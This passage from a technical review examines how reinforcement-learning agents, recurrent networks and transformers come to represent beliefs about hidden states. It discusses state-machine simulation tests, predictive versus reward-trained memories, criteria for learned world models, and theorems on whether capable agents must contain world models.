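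The researchers estimated the mutual information between the network's activity and the belief, which is how many bits of information the activity carries about the belief. The maze has 51 places and two layouts, or 102 states, so complete knowledge amounts to log₂ 102 ≈ 6.7 bits. The agents with the best policies reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Information and reward tended to rise together during training, with a correlation of 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in four other tasks.

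An agent that recognises the crossroads needs only one bit, the layout, to turn the right way. The other 5.7 bits describe how far along the corridor the agent is. The network probably keeps them because it has to estimate value, and with discounting the treasure is worth more as the agent gets closer.

Lambrechts and colleagues also ran a test much like the one missing from the mouse studies, adding hidden variables that did not affect reward. These variables drifted at random, and the agent sensed them imprecisely. The information about them in the network's activity fell during training, and kept falling long after the agent had found the best policy, but it didn't disappear. With four irrelevant variables, the activity still contained more information about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them.

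As a measure of belief, mutual information would give the same score to a network that stored only the belief and one that stored a complete record of its past, because the belief can be computed from the record.

### State machine simulation

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, used a test that can tell these two networks apart. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks, using prediction errors, and on four two-armed bandits, using reward. Each task had an exact Bayesian solution, and the trained networks behaved almost exactly like it. They then tested whether the networks also stored the same information as that solution.

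The test treats each agent as a state machine, which has a memory state, a rule for updating it after each input, and a rule for producing an output. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a map φ from N's states to M's states that meets two conditions:

- if both machines receive the same inputs, φ always turns N's present state into M's present state;
- M's output from the state φ(s) is the same as N's output from s.

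If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

Suppose the task is to predict the tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely at first. The Bayesian solution only needs to count heads and tails. After either heads, tails, heads or tails, heads, heads, it gives the next toss a probability of (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.6 of being heads. A network that stored the whole sequence could make identical predictions. Each sequence maps to one pair of counts, so the counter simulates this network. The counts can't be mapped back to a sequence, because two heads and one tail could have come in three different orders. After 20 tosses, the counter has 21 possible states and the network has more than a million.

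Decoding a belief from a network's activity tests only the map from the network to the belief, and usually only that map's first condition. The reverse map, from the belief to the network, shows whether the activity contains anything besides the belief.

Mikulik and colleagues trained a small neural network to act as φ and measured how far the mapped states and outputs were from the correct ones. The Bayesian agents simulated the trained networks well, but the reverse was not always true. The researchers suspect that the trained networks retained unnecessary information, such as the order of events, because training did not reward them for discarding it. In the bandit tasks, even the activity of untrained networks mapped closely onto the Bayesian states, much like that of the random networks of Hennig and colleagues.

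### Learning a memory from reward or from prediction

Kuo and colleagues used the same test to compare two ways of training an agent's memory. Both agents have a recurrent layer of 256 units, followed by a bottleneck of 4 to 16 units that feeds the policy. Reward trains all of one agent, a design known as RL², but only the policy of the other, whose memory learns by predicting.

The predictive agent's bottleneck represents a probability distribution q over some internal variables m. Two decoders take a sample of m and the agent's action, and predict the next observation and the next reward. Training increases this total:

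log p(next observation | m, a) + log p(next reward | m, a) − β × KL(new q ‖ old q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q has changed since the previous step. It discourages the memory from changing unless the change improves predictions. The weight β is 0.01.

Kuo and colleagues tested the agents on six kinds of task:

- a two-armed bandit, where each arm pays out with its own fixed, unknown probability;
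- changing bandits, where each arm switches unseen between two payout probabilities;
- the tiger problem, with sounds that are 80% or 70% accurate;
- a moving tiger, which changes sides with probability 0.1 at every step;
- an "oracle" bandit with eleven arms, where one arm pays little but reveals which other arm is best;
- a cart that has to find a hidden goal at one end of a track or the other, using noisy rewards.

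Both agents earned close to the best possible reward in most of these tasks, but their memories differed more than their rewards did. The table gives the mean squared error of the mapped states, multiplied by 100, for the bottleneck layers.

| Task | Network to belief, reward only | Network to belief, predictive | Belief to network, reward only | Belief to network, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
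| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Changing bandit (identical arms) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Tiger, 80% accurate | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Moving tiger, 80% accurate | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

In the tiger tasks and the changing bandit, the researchers could decode the belief from the agent trained only on reward about as accurately as from the predictive agent, or more accurately. Decoding accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the predictive agent's memory in these tasks. The predictive agent did better on the reverse mapping, from the belief to the network's state, which suggests that its bottleneck held less information besides the belief.

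The sizes of these errors may not be comparable between agents. Mikulik and colleagues put the activity on a common scale before comparing it. Kuo and colleagues follow their procedure but don't mention this step, and without it an agent whose activity covered a wider range would get a larger error for that reason alone.

The compact memory also appeared only in the bottleneck. In the two-armed bandit, the error for mapping beliefs to the recurrent layer was 11.4 in the agent trained only on reward and 21.4 in the predictive agent. A neuroscientist who recorded only from the recurrent layer would not find a compact memory in either agent.

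### Where the memory affected performance

In the oracle bandit, the best of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, gives a tenth of the best arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is best. An agent has six pulls. If it pulls the oracle first and then the best arm five times, its total reward averages 25.55 before discounting. If it instead tries the first ten arms one by one until it finds the best, then keeps pulling that arm, the average is 14.4.

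The predictive agent learned the best policy. The agent trained only on reward learned to pull the oracle first but didn't consistently use the information it gained. Its memory was also far from the belief in both directions, so in this task, unlike in the tiger tasks, simple decoding would have revealed the problem.

The other task that separated the agents was the moving tiger with 70% accurate sounds. Because old sounds become unreliable, even an endless run of sounds from the left can't raise the belief that the tiger is on the left above 0.92. At that belief, opening the right-hand door gains less than 2 points on average, so small errors in the belief can turn a gain into a loss. Only the predictive agent came close to the best possible reward.

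Kuo and colleagues then tested agents trained on this task with 80% accurate sounds, without further training. The predictive agent averaged a return of −15.9 and the other agent −25.6. The researchers call the predictive agent's result near-optimal. But if these returns are discounted, as in the paper's description of the task, an agent that listened at every step of a 30-step episode would also score about −16. The predictive agent may therefore have done better because it made fewer heavily penalized mistakes, not because it took advantage of the clearer sounds.

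In another test, the oracle bandit's best arm was always among the first five arms during training and among the other five afterwards. The predictive agent learned the new version considerably faster.

Prediction does not seem to be enough to produce a compact memory. Many of Mikulik and colleagues' networks had learned only by predicting, and the researchers suspected that these also remembered too much. When Kuo and colleagues removed the penalty for changing q, the error for mapping the oracle agent's bottleneck to the belief rose from 0.08 to 24.4, though the penalty mattered much less in the changing bandits. A narrow bottleneck is not enough either, since both agents had one. Using reward as well to train the predictive agent's memory brought no consistent improvement.

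### When has a network learned a model of the world?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria for deciding when a result like this is meaningful. To begin with, a simple function, such as a weighted sum, must recover some aspect of the world from the network's activity. They then call the world model:

- "learned" if no equally simple function could recover the same thing from the network's input;
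- "emergent" if no equally simple function could recover it from the network's output;
- "causal" if it affects the output, so that changing it in the network changes the output as expected.

The tiger tasks show how much these conditions matter. In the ordinary version, the belief depends only on the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right. If the input includes the whole history, a weighted sum of the input gives this difference, so a network that represents it has not learned much. When the tiger can move, the weight an old sound should get depends on the sounds around it, so a fixed weighted sum no longer gives the belief.

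The predictive agent has more trouble with the second criterion. With 80% accurate sounds and a tiger that stays in place, an agent with a belief b that the tiger is on the left should predict a sound from the left with probability

0.8 × b + 0.2 × (1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.6 × b

The correct prediction is therefore the belief on a different scale, so training an agent to make that prediction practically trains it to output its belief. Reading the belief so accurately from the agent trained only on reward is more remarkable, even though that agent's memory is less tidy.

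State machine simulation partly covers the third criterion. To test outputs, the researchers replaced the bottleneck's activity with a state calculated from the belief and let the network choose an action. In the oracle bandit, the resulting difference in return was 0.03 for the predictive agent and 0.12 for the other agent. If the policy had depended on something in the bottleneck other than the belief, the replacement should have disrupted the policy.

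### Larger agents and language models

Nobody can calculate the exact belief in a complicated video game, so researchers can't check larger agents this way. Some of these agents still have a similar design to the predictive agent. The best known is Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and then practises inside that model. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes how one version, DreamerV3, works. A recurrent memory first predicts the present internal state. The agent then revises this prediction using the actual observation, and learns to reconstruct the observation from the result. These steps resemble the prediction and correction steps of a belief update. When the agent practises, it skips the correction and runs the model on its own predictions.

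The resemblance does not guarantee a good memory. Keller and colleagues let DreamerV3 agents explore Craftax, a game about gathering resources and making tools, without reward from the game. More practice inside the learned model made the agents better at first but worse at adapting afterwards. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in Dreamer's long-term memory. Across their vision-based tasks of this kind, agents did best with a form of curiosity that has a separate memory of recent events.

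Designers can also improve the memory by training it to predict more. In his thesis, Lambrechts found that agents learned faster and represented their past better when their world models predicted extra information that was available only during training. Robots trained in simulation have such information, unlike animals.

Transformers don't have a recurrent memory, but they too can represent beliefs. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained one to predict the next symbol in sequences from a process with three hidden states. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners, and the correct beliefs for this process form a fractal. A weighted sum of the transformer's activity reproduced this fractal. Because a belief can occupy a small part of a network's activity, this finding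 is compatible with the result from the mouse corridors, where a transformer predicted well but had similar activity in look-alike places.

An alternative is to make the beliefs explicit from the start. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a description of the task and ten recorded attempts, then writes a POMDP as code. A standard algorithm calculates beliefs from the code, and the language model revises the code to make the recorded observations more probable under those beliefs. The resulting agents' beliefs became more concentrated on the true state as they acted, and the agents were competitive with DreamerV3 agents trained on 330 times as many episodes.

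Anyone can read such a model without a decoder. However, the researchers had to specify which variables make up a state, and performance fell when they withheld information about what things in the environment meant. The method therefore does little to explain how an animal could discover hidden states from scratch.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

The experiments show that some successful agents develop beliefs. Several recent theorems concern whether all of them must. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of up to n steps to complete in order. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that the agent's choices then determine the probability P of every transition in the environment, with an error of at most

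√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals and observing which it pursues. For example, suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts, and the agent must aim to open it either more than k times in ten attempts or at most k times. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 6 and "at most k" when k is 7. An observer who has never seen the door can infer from this switch that it opens about two times in three.

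For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 if n is 51, and at most 0.011 if n is 5,001. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, since with a probability of 0.01 and n of 51, the error could be 0.02, twice the probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the transitions can be recovered from an agent that is good only at achieving immediate outcomes.

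Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it doesn't apply to tasks in which beliefs matter. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) each prove a theorem that extends the idea.

| Theorem | Assumptions about the agent | Partial observability | What the agent must have |
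|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Makes no random choices; does well on every goal up to a given length | No; also assumes a finite, unchanging environment where every state can be reached from every other | Approximate transition probabilities |
| Cifuentes | May choose at random; needs less general ability | Yes | Enough knowledge to reconstruct the environment approximately |
| Nayebi | May choose at random; loses little reward on average over a range of tasks | Yes | Approximate transition probabilities if it sees the state; a belief-like memory if it doesn't |

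The tiger problem shows why partial observability should require memory. If an agent had the same memory after two sounds from the left as after two from the right, it would have to act the same way in both cases, and would do badly in at least one. But a single task requires only the distinctions that matter for that task. These theorems concern agents that are good at many tasks, so the agent that counts sounds, which is good at one, doesn't contradict them. They also don't imply that a mouse trained to lick for water has a belief about anything that doesn't affect the water.

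The theorems also use the term "world model" differently from Li and colleagues. There is no consensus on what it means, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory. For Richens and colleagues, an agent contains a world model if an observer could work out the transition probabilities from its choices. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would qualify. Li and colleagues describe a similar program, which predicts every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the list of moves, but they don't count it as having a model of the game. They require the network to contain a representation of the world's present state, but not of how actions change it. A theorem based on the first definition could therefore apply to a monkey, and a neuroscientist would still not know where to look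 for its beliefs, or whether any group of neurons represents them in a form that a decoder could read.
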